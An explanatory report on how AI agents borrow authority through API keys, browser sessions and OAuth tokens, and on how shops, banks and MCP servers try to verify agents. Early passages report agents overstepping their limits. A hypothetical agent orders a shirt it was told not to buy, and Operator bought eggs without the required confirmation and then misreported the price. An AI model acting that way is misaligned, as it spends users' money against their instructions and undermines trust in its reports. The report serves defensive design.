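# The accountability gap when AI agents act on payment, API and infrastructure systems

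## What a service can and cannot tell about an agent's request

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions in other systems. People and companies now use agents to buy goods, change live computer systems and call APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program request data or actions from another). An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that gives it its authority. The receiving system is the shop, bank, API or infrastructure service that gets the agent's request and must accept or refuse it.

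A receiving system can usually check that a request came with a valid login or key. It often cannot check who approved this particular action, whether a person or a program sent it, or what the principal told the agent not to do. The accountability gap is the difference between what the system can verify and what anyone would need to know to say who authorised the request and within what limits. The gap can arise in a growing number of places. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. Tools that take actions make up a rising share.

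### One purchase, three sets of records

Luitel (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical purchase in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user connects a shopping account to an agent and approves standing access, including checkout. Some weeks later, the user tells the agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. Its request carries a valid access token, a usually short-lived credential that an authorization server issues for use at a receiving system. The shop's software checks the token, finds that it permits checkout and accepts the order. The payment service charges the user, who disputes the charge.

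Each company then looks up what it has.

| Company | What its records hold | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | An order through the user's account, with a usable token | Which particular agent placed the order, and whether the user wanted it |
| Agent's provider | The instruction to search and not to buy | Whether the charge arose from that task |
| Payment service | The charge, perhaps under a different label for the same customer | What the user asked for |

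Even if every entry is accurate, the records can't settle the dispute, because nothing in them links the charge to the task. Luitel compares this with doctoral research that followed organisations through years of data-breach records, where one history broke into several incomplete ones when an identifier changed or failed to match. Matching the identifiers would lead an investigator to the transaction but would not show whether the user had authorised it.

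The provider's log contains the instruction not to buy, which is some evidence that the user didn't authorize the purchase. But the log shows only what the user typed in one conversation, and the same user could have approved a purchase in another or ordered the shirt by hand through the same account. The provider, which owns the log, also has a stake in the outcome. The log didn't help the shop at the time of sale, because the provider never sent it the restriction and the shop had no reason to refuse.

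In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so it could search, which also let it use the credit cards he had saved there. Operator bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $31.43, and Fowler found out from an alert on his phone. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. That safeguard was part of OpenAI's product, and when it failed, the order went through.

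This is one journalist's experience with a preview product, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. But it complicates the shirt example, because Luitel assumes that all the records are accurate, whereas Operator reported a total of $19.68, almost $12 too low.

A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Banks were still working on this problem in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks want AI shopping transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

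### The basic terms

A credential is data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or authority, such as a password, key or token. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request; the shop does this when it recognises the user's account and the agent's provider. Authorization establishes what the requester may do; the shop checks whether the token permits checkout. The scope of a credential is the set of actions it permits. The token's scope included checkout because the user had approved that weeks earlier. Today's instruction narrowed the task but did not change the token's scope, and the shop could enforce only the scope.

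*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) distinguishes resource scoping, which sets the data, tools and services an agent may use, from task scoping, which sets the actions or workflows it may carry out. Resources are countable, and ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that a certain folder is read-only. Task limits are harder to enforce this way because tasks are often open-ended and hard to write down as a list of operations. Access to a shopping account is a resource permission, while "look but do not buy" is a task limit, which in the shirt case existed only as a sentence in a chat.

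An agent can present its principal's authority to the shop by impersonation or by delegation. In impersonation the agent uses its principal's own credential, so that its requests look like the principal's. In delegation the agent acts under a grant that names both the principal and the agent. The standard definitions come from Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification for trading one token for another within OAuth, the common protocol for giving an application access to an account. Under impersonation, they write, A "is indistinguishable from B" as far as the receiving system is concerned. Under delegation A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is representing B. (They call both A and B principals, as security specifications often do.)

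Fowler's agent bought the eggs by impersonating him. He logged in as himself, and the agent continued from there. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people regularly give agents their personal and work credentials, and a consumer-facing business may then struggle to tell the agent from a human. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper edited by South (2025), reports that agents' API calls often look the same in logs as the user's own actions.

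With delegation, the shop's log would show that an agent had ordered the shirt, and for whom. The shop would still not know that the agent had been told not to buy, unless the grant also included that limit.

### What a third party should be able to verify

South and colleagues gave an early and compact statement of what is missing. When a person hands a task to an AI system, they argue, third parties should be able to verify

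- that the entity they are dealing with is an AI agent,
- that it acts on behalf of a specific human user, and
- that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions.

The egg purchase fails the first condition, because a login by the account holder does not reveal that an agent is involved. The shirt purchase is harder to classify because the result depends on what "permissions" means. If the shop could confirm that an agent was calling, that it acted for this user, and that its token allowed checkout, the purchase would meet every condition on a loose reading and still go through. The conditions rule it out only if "permissions" means permission for the current task.

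South and colleagues intend the stricter reading. They call current ways of limiting agents one-sided because the receiving system doesn't learn what the limits are, whether a user sets them in a firm prompt or the company deploying the agent blocks certain actions or websites. They propose that the user sign a delegation token, which can include limits on scope, an expiry time and a summary of the goal.

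The missing information may also concern what the agent is able to do. In an invented example from the same paper, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal gives it access to everything the physician could see, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it produces a diagnosis from the written material, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. Nobody exceeded their permissions, but if the portal had known the agent's limitations, it could have asked for a human to review the video.

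### Luitel's five requirements

The conditions above describe a single encounter between an agent and a service. A dispute like the one over the shirt involves several companies and arises afterward. Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place to settle such a dispute.

1. A binding between the user's account, the agent and the task. The agent's provider writes all of these into an authorization record and signs it digitally, so that the shop and the payment service can check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it.
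2. Limits specific to the task. The provider keeps the user's original words and converts them into rules that other systems can apply: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, pass no purchasing power to another agent. The user approves this version before the agent starts.
3. Linkage across the companies. A reference unique to the job travels with each request and appears in every company's records. It contains no name or account number and confers no authority by itself. Even a random identifier can connect a person's activity across services, so Luitel would keep it short-lived and show it only to the companies taking part.
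4. A check before each action. At checkout the shop compares the proposed purchase with the signed rule, and a ban on buying blocks the order even though the token would allow it. A bank transfer or the release of medical records could trigger a fresh request for confirmation.
5. Tamper-evident records, meaning records in which later changes are detectable. The shop logs the agent, the task reference, the rule, the time, the decision and the outcome, while the provider keeps the instruction and the approved rule. The user gets a plain-language receipt which explains that the agent attempted a purchase and that the shop blocked it.

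The check at checkout would have stopped the shirt purchase. The binding, the limits and the linkage give the shop something to check the request against, and the records matter if someone complains later. The design is demanding because a shop that ignores the signed rule, or cannot interpret it, can rely only on the token.

Translating a user's instruction into a formal rule is another weak point. South and colleagues consider natural language too imprecise to serve as a security policy by itself; for example, people differ on what counts as "sensitive data". Like Luitel, they would have software draft the formal rule and the user approve it, but users may approve a bad draft. Luitel would keep the original words so that investigators can compare them with the rule, which helps explain a mistake but does not prevent it.

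Who signs the record also matters if the user and the provider end up in a dispute. In Luitel's design the provider signs the authorization record, while in South and colleagues' design the user signs the delegation token. A record that the provider wrote and signed is weaker evidence of what the user wanted than one the user signed.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's approved limits in signed mandates, already meets some of the requirements in Luitel's assessment. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill of July 2026, would generally require agents to keep real-time records but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. Records of what agents did have tended to lag behind the rules that govern them. *Right to History* (2026) makes this point about agent software more broadly. Several research systems set bounds on agents or enforce policies while they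 run, and popular developer tools let a human pause or approve an action, but none of the systems or tools it examines leaves a lasting record that an outsider could verify.

### Sender, permission and liability

Who sent a request, what the principal permitted and who answers for the result are separate questions, though discussions of agents often treat them as one. The distinction rarely matters with a human shopper. The person who wants a shirt also chooses it, holds the password and clicks the button, so identifying the sender usually answers the other two questions. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent these roles may belong to different entities. For example, the user may request the shirt while the model chooses the action, the provider's application holds the token and the shop receives the order.

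Authenticating the sender of a request has two parts, which South's white paper separates. The first is confirming the identity of the agent software. The second is confirming the user's identity and recording the user's intent to delegate.

Authentication does not establish what the principal permitted. Surapani and colleagues treat it as necessary but insufficient, because a service can identify exactly which agent is calling and still be unable to determine whether that agent may take this action, for this person, as part of this task. Better agent credentials would therefore have improved the shop's log but would not have stopped the sale.

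Who is liable for the result of an agent's request depends on law and contract. Fowler knew which agent had bought the eggs, and OpenAI conceded that Operator had made a mistake, but neither fact determines who pays. A company can also try to settle liability in advance through its terms and conditions, without identifying who sent a request. An interviewee in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) described liability as "wide open", with companies negotiating it among themselves and no standard for when an agent buys something the user did not intend.

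### Why scripts raised these problems less sharply

An ordinary script that looks up shirt prices follows steps that a developer wrote. Even if its key allows purchases, it will not check out unless someone wrote code for that, and after an incident an investigator can read the code to see what it was meant to do. An agent with the same key is not limited to steps written in advance, and may do anything the key permits if it judges that this serves the goal.

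Conventional software takes instructions through clicks, forms and menu choices, which South's white paper describes as a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent may instead get a forwarded email thread, or a photograph of an invoice with a spoken command, and has to work out what the user wants and how much authority it has. Planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents may also come between the request and the action.

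The developer also cannot always list in advance which systems the agent will touch, because agents discover tools and other agents while they run. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore argues for validating every action, at the time of the request, against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited. Security engineers normally give a program the least access it needs, which is hard to do when nobody can fully predict those needs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for public comment on this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST. They also ask how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie its actions back to human authorization.

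Agents differ from scripts in degree. Scripts also have bugs, and people gave them overly broad keys long before agents existed. NIST's blog post describes shared passwords and excessive access as decades-old failings that agents make worse. South's white paper finds that existing methods work well when an agent runs inside one organisation, with the user present and a single system managing identities. Problems arise when requests pass between companies that share neither identifiers nor rules.

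The shirt and the eggs are cases of this kind, which official work has not yet covered. Booth and colleagues limit the first NIST project to agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources and mention public-facing and individual agents as possible later work. By November 2026, the NIST centre running the project had released a summary of the comments it received and was still inviting more, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence").

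## How agents borrow authority through keys, sessions and access tokens

An agent usually enters another system with authority that a person or company already has there. A developer may give it an API key, or a user may let it operate a logged-in browser or approve an OAuth grant, after which the agent's application receives an access token. The method affects how much the receiving system can learn about the agent and how easily anyone can stop it.

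| | API key | Logged-in browser session | OAuth access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A secret string, often pasted into its settings | Control of a browser that stores the user's session cookie | A token for one service, often with a second token for renewing it |
| What the receiving system sees | The account that owns the key | The user, apparently clicking and typing | A valid grant from the user, its scope and often the application that obtained it |
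| How long the authority lasts | Until someone replaces or deletes the key | Until the session expires or the user logs out | Often minutes or hours for the token, but possibly months for the grant behind it |
| How to revoke it | Delete the key, which cuts off every program that uses it | End the session or change the password, after which the user must log in again | Withdraw the application's grant, which leaves the user's own login alone |

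### Shared API keys

An API key is a secret string that a service issues to a customer's account. A program sends the key with each request, and the service uses it to look up the account. This works well enough for one program with one job. If a company gives the same key to five agents, their requests all appear to come from a single caller, and the service's log cannot show which agent deleted a file or placed an order.

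Stolen keys cause the same confusion. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and products for identifying agents, points out that anyone who has a key can make unlimited, cryptographically identical copies of it. A thief's requests therefore carry the same evidence of who sent them as the agent's. The company can delete the key, but that stops all five agents and any other software that depends on it.

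Some companies keep the key away from the agent by using a token vault, which stores credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. The company can then cut off one agent by cancelling its reference. But if the vault makes the call with the original key, the service at the other end still receives only the key, so the improvement is limited to the company's own records and controls.

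### Browser sessions

A website recognises a logged-in user by a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser stores at login and sends back with every later request. When an agent operates the browser, the browser sends the same cookie, so the agent's searches, clicks and payments appear to come from the user, although the speed or pattern of the clicks may suggest automation.

The user sees no consent screen and sets no scope. The agent can do whatever the account holder can do on the site, so a user who only wants it to compare prices also lets it read the order history, use the saved cards and place orders. Operator had this kind of access when it bought Fowler's eggs.

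South's white paper warns that agents which control visual interfaces bypass API-based authorization altogether. A company might limit what programs can do through its API but leave the same functions open to an agent on its website. Many sites ask for the password again or send a code to the user's phone before a sensitive action. This helps if the user reads the prompt, but much less if the agent can read the inbox or messages where the code arrives. Sites could try to block all automated visitors, but this would shut out agents that users legitimately sent. The white paper favors having web agents authenticate themselves instead.

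### An OAuth grant, from consent screen to API call

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an OAuth grant under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. A user asks a desktop assistant to fetch a board presentation from a company file store that the assistant has never contacted before. The steps are the same if the agent wants to use a shop:

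1. The agent's application contacts the shop without a token. The shop refuses the request and tells the application which authorization server it trusts.
2. The application identifies itself to that server and opens a page there in the user's browser. Its request names the shop and the scopes it wants, such as searching the catalogue and checking out.
3. The user logs in on that page, reads the consent screen and approves the scopes. The password goes to the authorization server, and the agent never receives it.
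4. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the application exchanges the code for an access token. The application also has to reveal a random secret whose hash (a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse) it sent in step 2, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The application attaches the token to every request. The shop checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this shop, and that its scope covers the operation.

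None of these steps includes the user's instruction to find a shirt but not buy it. The user gives that instruction later, perhaps several weeks later, as text for the model to read, and the application then reuses the token it has. If that token has expired, the application can get another with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that spares the user from approving the same access again. *Overlaying Governance* points out that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it. Dissanayaka similarly notes that OAuth captures consent once, after which the agent may make hundreds of calls that the user never pictured.

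An agent can keep its authority after a short-lived token expires. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* lists OAuth tokens, API keys and service accounts among the persistent credentials that organisations commonly use for agents.

If the shop has separate scopes for searching and checkout, a more careful application would request only the search scope and return to the user when it needs to buy something. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification recommends this pattern, which it calls step-up authorization. The shop refuses the purchase and names the missing scope, and the application sends the user back to the authorization server to approve that scope.

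This would have blocked the shirt purchase the first time, but it may not block later ones. The specification recommends that an application asking for a new scope also ask again for the scopes it already had, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. Once the user has approved one purchase, the application holds a token for both searching and buying. The next "search, do not buy" task then starts with a token that can buy, unless the application keeps a narrower one for such tasks.

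### Naming the agent in the token

An ordinary access token may identify the application that obtained it. That application could be running many agents, however, or a person could be clicking its buttons. On-behalf-of token exchange adds the missing name. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorization server, which issues a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. A simplified one for the shirt might contain:

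```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://shop.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-17" },
  "scope": "catalog:read checkout",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the authorization server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the shop that may accept it. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The remaining fields give the scope and the expiry time. The authorization server signs the token so the shop can detect any alteration.

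If the agent were impersonating the user, the token would have the same "sub" field and no "act" field, and the shop would record a purchase by user 4821. With both fields, the shop can record that shopping agent 17 placed the order for user 4821. It can also treat agents differently from people, for example by asking for confirmation before an agent checks out. If agent 17 misbehaves, the shop can block it without locking the user out.

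The shop still can't see today's instruction, so this token would let the shirt purchase through. The shop also can't tell from the "act" field how well the authorization server verified the agent, or whether "shopping-agent-17" refers to one running copy or to a product with millions of users. The extra name is useful only if the shop's software reads and stores the field.

### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

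Much of the current debate about OAuth and agents concerns MCP. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools such as "search catalogue" and "place order". The agent's application, called the client, fetches the list, and the model chooses which tools to call. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits recently passed 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. The figure indicates wide adoption, though it isn't a count of users, since automated systems often download the same software repeatedly.

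The Model Context Protocol (MCP) originally had no authentication. Its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025) shows that an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 arrived with the revision of 26 March 2025, about ten months before the January 2026 date given by Otsuka and colleagues. Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to name the server each token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another. The November 2025 revision let servers ask for additional scopes as a client needs them. The version of 28 July 2026 tightened the checks on which authorization server a response came from and was still the latest in November 2026, according to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

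Authorization remains optional in that version, so a company can follow the specification and still run a server that anyone may call. The OAuth rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its local environment, and in practice these may well be API keys.

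Otsuka and colleagues report several weaknesses in MCP authorization, two of which apply to the shirt purchase. One is that an agent that has authenticated to a server implicitly gains access to every tool there, with no check on individual tools. This claim is too strong for the current protocol, which says that clients must send the token with every request and that servers should refuse a request if its token lacks the necessary scope. A server may determine the necessary scope from the details of the request, so a shop can accept a token for searches but refuse it for orders.

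However, the specification does not require a server to define a separate scope for each tool. If a shop puts every tool under one broad scope, a single login gives access to all of them, as Otsuka and colleagues describe. If the server doesn't indicate which scopes a client needs, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic functions, but the shop decides what goes in it.

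The other reported weakness is that a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent, policy decision or chain of principals that justified it. This is mostly true. The token links the call to a grant, and the authorization server can record who approved that grant and when, but the standard request has no field for the task or the user's limits on it. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes two changes that make calls somewhat easier to follow. Clients should now identify themselves on each request, and a documented convention covers passing along trace identifiers, which help engineers match log entries from different systems. The client supplies both, and neither shows what the user approved.

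More information can be lost when the MCP server calls another service, as it often must to do the work. The specification forbids the server to forward the client's token because, as Dissanayaka explains, each server could then replay a token it was only meant to pass on. The server must instead obtain its own credential for the next call. This is sound security practice, but the next service then receives the server's credential and possibly no information about the user or the agent. In October 2025, South's white paper noted that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that companies often relied on custom arrangements.

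### How common each practice is

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Both figures come from a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which promotes its own agent-management platform in the survey's press release (Gravitee, 2026). Gravitee therefore has a commercial interest in showing that companies manage agents badly. The figures may still be accurate, but they should be compared with other evidence.

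Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, give a similar picture, although identity software vendors commissioned both. Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) presents the results of one, and Strata presents the results of the other. The results are self-reported, and an organisation may use several methods at once.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live MCP servers and examined how each authenticates its callers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet.

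| Source | Static, shared or human credentials | Separate identity or OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, survey of organisations | 45.6% shared API keys | 21.9% treat agents as independent identities |
| Aembit, survey of organisations | 43% shared service accounts; 31% human users' identities | 52% workload identities, which identify a running program |
| Strata, survey of organisations | 44% static API keys; 43% usernames and passwords; 35% shared service accounts | No comparable figure |
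| *A First Measurement Study*, 7,973 servers | 29% static tokens or API keys | 30.45% OAuth |
| *Exposed by Design*, 414 servers | Most had no authentication or used static tokens | 8.2% OAuth |

The surveys give different figures for shared credentials, partly because their questions covered different things. A service account, for example, is an account for software and may use a key, a password or something else. But in all of the surveys, a large minority of organisations report credentials that can't be used to tell one agent from another, or an agent from a person. In the survey that Aembit commissioned, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from AI agent activity.

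The server measurements don't depend on what companies believe about themselves, but they cover only one side of the connection. A server that accepts OAuth may still receive requests from an agent impersonating its user. In the larger study, about 41% of servers used neither OAuth nor static credentials, and many exposed their tools without any authentication. An open server is reasonable if it offers only public information, as some of these may. But *Exposed by Design* found 687 instances of tools for running operating-system commands on servers that required no credential, and those clearly need protection. Some of the static tokens it found elsewhere were predictable or even blank.

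The two measurements differ widely on OAuth, at 30% and 8%, and neither necessarily represents the servers that handle most traffic. There is also little direct evidence about browser sessions. The closest figure is the 31% of organisations that let agents operate under human identities, but it also covers other forms of impersonation and leaves out consumers like Fowler.

Revocation is often crude as well. Woollacott's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that about half of organisations in the Aembit survey (49%) control their agents by disabling identities or revoking tokens, while 42% shut down the computing environment in which the agent runs. Only 33% remove or change an agent's access policies in real time, which would let them withdraw one permission and leave the agent working.

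### Poor deployment and the limits of OAuth

One objection is that the standards are adequate but companies use them badly. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that MCP doesn't need a fundamentally new model for managing access. Enterprises have dealt with offline access, long-running background work and requests for extra permissions for many years. Tabata wants them to apply established practice consistently to MCP clients, servers and the services behind them.

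Much of the evidence suggests that companies can make agents' access safer without new research. They can require a login for tools that run operating-system commands, replace shared keys with a separate credential for each agent, and define narrower scopes. They can also have each server check that tokens were issued for it, and use token exchange so that logs name both the user and the agent. Otsuka and colleagues likewise find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. Their criticism is limited to agents that start sub-agents without human oversight, which they say OAuth is structurally unable to govern.

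Good practice could even have prevented the shirt purchase, if the shop had offered a search-only scope and the agent's application had used it. But suppose the user tells the agent to buy one shirt for less than $30, and it buys three, or one for $45. The agent needs permission to check out, so even a careful application would give it a token that allows it. The purchase breaks the user's instructions even though the authorization server issued the token correctly and the shop checked it properly.

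A scope is usually a label, such as "checkout", that can't express most of what a user asks for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, finds that MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, standardise only coarse scopes. Several research systems go further and tie permission to a particular operation. In one, SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of the operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches. A custodian like this could refuse the purchase of the $45 shirt. But somebody has to describe every sensitive operation in a form that software can compare, and the user has to approve each description.

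Asking the user for approval more often also has drawbacks. OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets an agent request approval when the user is away from the computer. The identity provider sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a token if the user accepts. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents would generate. South's white paper predicts that users will face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. The authorization server would then have a record of consent for every action, but that record would be poor evidence that the user had considered any of them.

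In step-up authorization, the agent triggers the request for more authority, and the protocol doesn't check whether the user's task calls for it. Dissanayaka leaves that check to the software around the agent, which has the user's request. This is sensible, but the shop still has to trust software it doesn't control. Zhou and Zhang note that approval can also become outdated, because an agent may prepare an action while it has permission and carry it out after the user has changed the plan.

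Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers acknowledge that the existing authorization model fits some agents poorly. Their *MCP roadmap* (2026), published in August, describes authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser", whereas many callers are now cloud programs acting for someone who isn't there. Their planning page states that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". The maintainers plan to support agent identities and standard token exchange, and to promote tokens that work only if the sender can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key.

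One stable extension lets an organisation connect its employees to approved MCP servers through its central login system, so employees no longer have to approve each application separately. The organisation can see and withdraw access in one place, which addresses many of the deployment failures. But an administrator may approve the access long before an employee gives the agent a task, so the approval contains even less information about what the employee wanted.

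Managing authority is even harder when an agent serves a whole team. If five colleagues share an agent in a chat channel and only two of them may see the payroll, the agent must determine whose authority applies to each request and who will read the answer. OAuth was designed for authorization by individual users, and South's white paper found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way.

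## Proving which agent is making the request

A name such as "shopping-agent-17" in a token leaves open what exactly it identifies. Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that an identity can attach to:

- The model is the trained artifact, including its weights (the numbers that training produces).
- The agent is a configured deployment of a model, with its own instructions, tools and credentials.
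- The workload is one running process on a particular machine.
- The delegated identity is a grant, such as an OAuth token, that traces the agent's authority back to a person or organisation.

Suppose the provider changes the shirt-buying agent's standing instructions so that it no longer asks before buying. The model's weights and the user's grant stay the same, and the process can still be verified as running on the provider's servers. A shop that checked all three would not detect the change. The user could also withdraw the grant without affecting the model, the configuration or the process.

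Knowing which model an agent uses is especially unhelpful for identifying the agent, because many companies can build agents on the same model. Developers publish model cards that describe a model's training and testing, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card does not cryptographically guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

Software and a running copy of it need different identifiers. Engineers working on OAuth have not always been precise about this distinction, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). If one copy of an agent malfunctions and starts placing orders, a shop that knows only the product's name must block every customer's copy or none. If the shop knows only the copy's identifier, it can block that copy but can't recognise others as the same product or set a rule for all of them, and thousands may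 run at once, some for only a few minutes.

### How a signed web request works

Websites often identify automated visitors by their IP address or their User-Agent header, a line of text that names the software. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that both methods are weak. Anyone can copy a User-Agent header, and an IP address registered to a cloud company may be rented by one of its customers. Sharing a secret with every site an agent visits is impractical beyond a few partners.

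Meunier and Major's proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. The agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key produced a signature. The proposal is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services to websites, and Major works at Google.

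A simplified signed request for the shirt search might look like this:

```http
GET /search?q=shirt HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example.com
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796482000; expires=1796482300;
  keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The process has five steps:

1. The operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own domain.
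2. The agent prepares its request and selects the parts to sign. These must include the shop's domain or the full address of the page, along with the location of the operator's keys and the times at which the signature was created and expires.
3. The agent signs those parts with the private key and adds three headers, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers and the location of the keys.
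4. The shop fetches the public key from that location, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the times.
5. If the check succeeds, the shop can attribute the request to the address where it found the key. It can then record, limit, allow or block requests from that address as it chooses.

The shop and the operator need no prior contact. The operator can also replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the shop identifies it by its address rather than its keys.

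### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major explicitly exclude authorisation, delegation and the authentication of human users from the protocol. In the shirt example, the signature would give the shop a record of the web address where the agent's key was published. An investigator could start from that address, but the shop would still accept the order.

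A signature may cover only a few parts of a request. The one above covers the shop's domain but not the page, the type of request or its contents. Until it expired, anyone who copied the headers could attach them to a different request to the same shop, such as an order. They would still need the user's access token for the order to go through. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which leaves plenty of time for misuse. Agents can reduce the risk by signing more of the request, but the protocol does not require them to sign the body, where an order would typically list the item and the price.

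A stolen key also keeps working for a while, because the draft defines no way to revoke it. The operator can only remove the key from the published list and wait for each site's saved copy to expire.

The address in a signature usually identifies a service or product. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and addresses for agents they want sites to tell apart, but warn against keys tied to individual people. A shop therefore shouldn't expect a signature to identify the user, and it may not identify the running copy of the agent either.

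### What Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds

In October 2025, Visa (2025) launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). Visa hosts agents' public keys in a "registry of approved agents" (VentureBeat, *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*), and shops or their infrastructure providers use them to check agents' signatures.

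 A valid signature therefore also shows that Visa has approved the agent.

The protocol adds three other things:

- A tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
- A nonce, a random value that the agent may use only once, lets the shop reject a copied request.
- With the consumer's consent, the agent can pass on details such as an email address, phone number, loyalty number or a reference to a saved card, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025).

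Cloudflare can check the signatures for a shop, so the shop doesn't have to change its systems. It confirms that the headers are present, finds the key, and checks the timestamps, the nonce and the tag. It then reconstructs the signed text and verifies the signature.

Visa describes this as confirming "transaction-specific authorization", but the checks that Lohe and Allen list show only that an approved agent declared that it was paying, at this shop and at this time. None of them compares the purchase with what the user asked for. The shirt-buying agent could attach the payment tag to its order and pass every check. To catch the mistake, the shop would also need a record of the user's instructions, which separate schemes such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are meant to provide.

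### Know-Your-Agent

Mastercard runs its own directory for its Agent Pay protocol, so an agent that works with both networks has to register twice. On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ payment network, announced a shared Know-Your-Agent framework to reduce this duplication. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* lists three areas of joint work:

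- tracing each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business,
- certifying agents against shared security and behaviour requirements, and
- monitoring agents continuously through identity and transaction signals.

Each network keeps its own verification and decisions. Dey reports for Reuters that each also keeps its own approval and risk-management processes. This seems to conflict with a promise from Ant International's chief innovation officer that an agent registered with Ant won't need to register again with the other two. The networks could perhaps share evidence about an agent and still reach different decisions, but they have only begun to look for common principles.

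The framework begins with payment systems in Singapore. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator.

### Identifying agents inside an organisation

A company that runs its own agents can identify each process directly. The most established method is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), usually with software called SPIRE. When a process asks for a credential, SPIRE checks its properties and issues a short-lived certificate or token, so nobody has to enrol each copy of an agent by hand. The process presents this credential to other services, which can tell it apart from other copies of the same agent.

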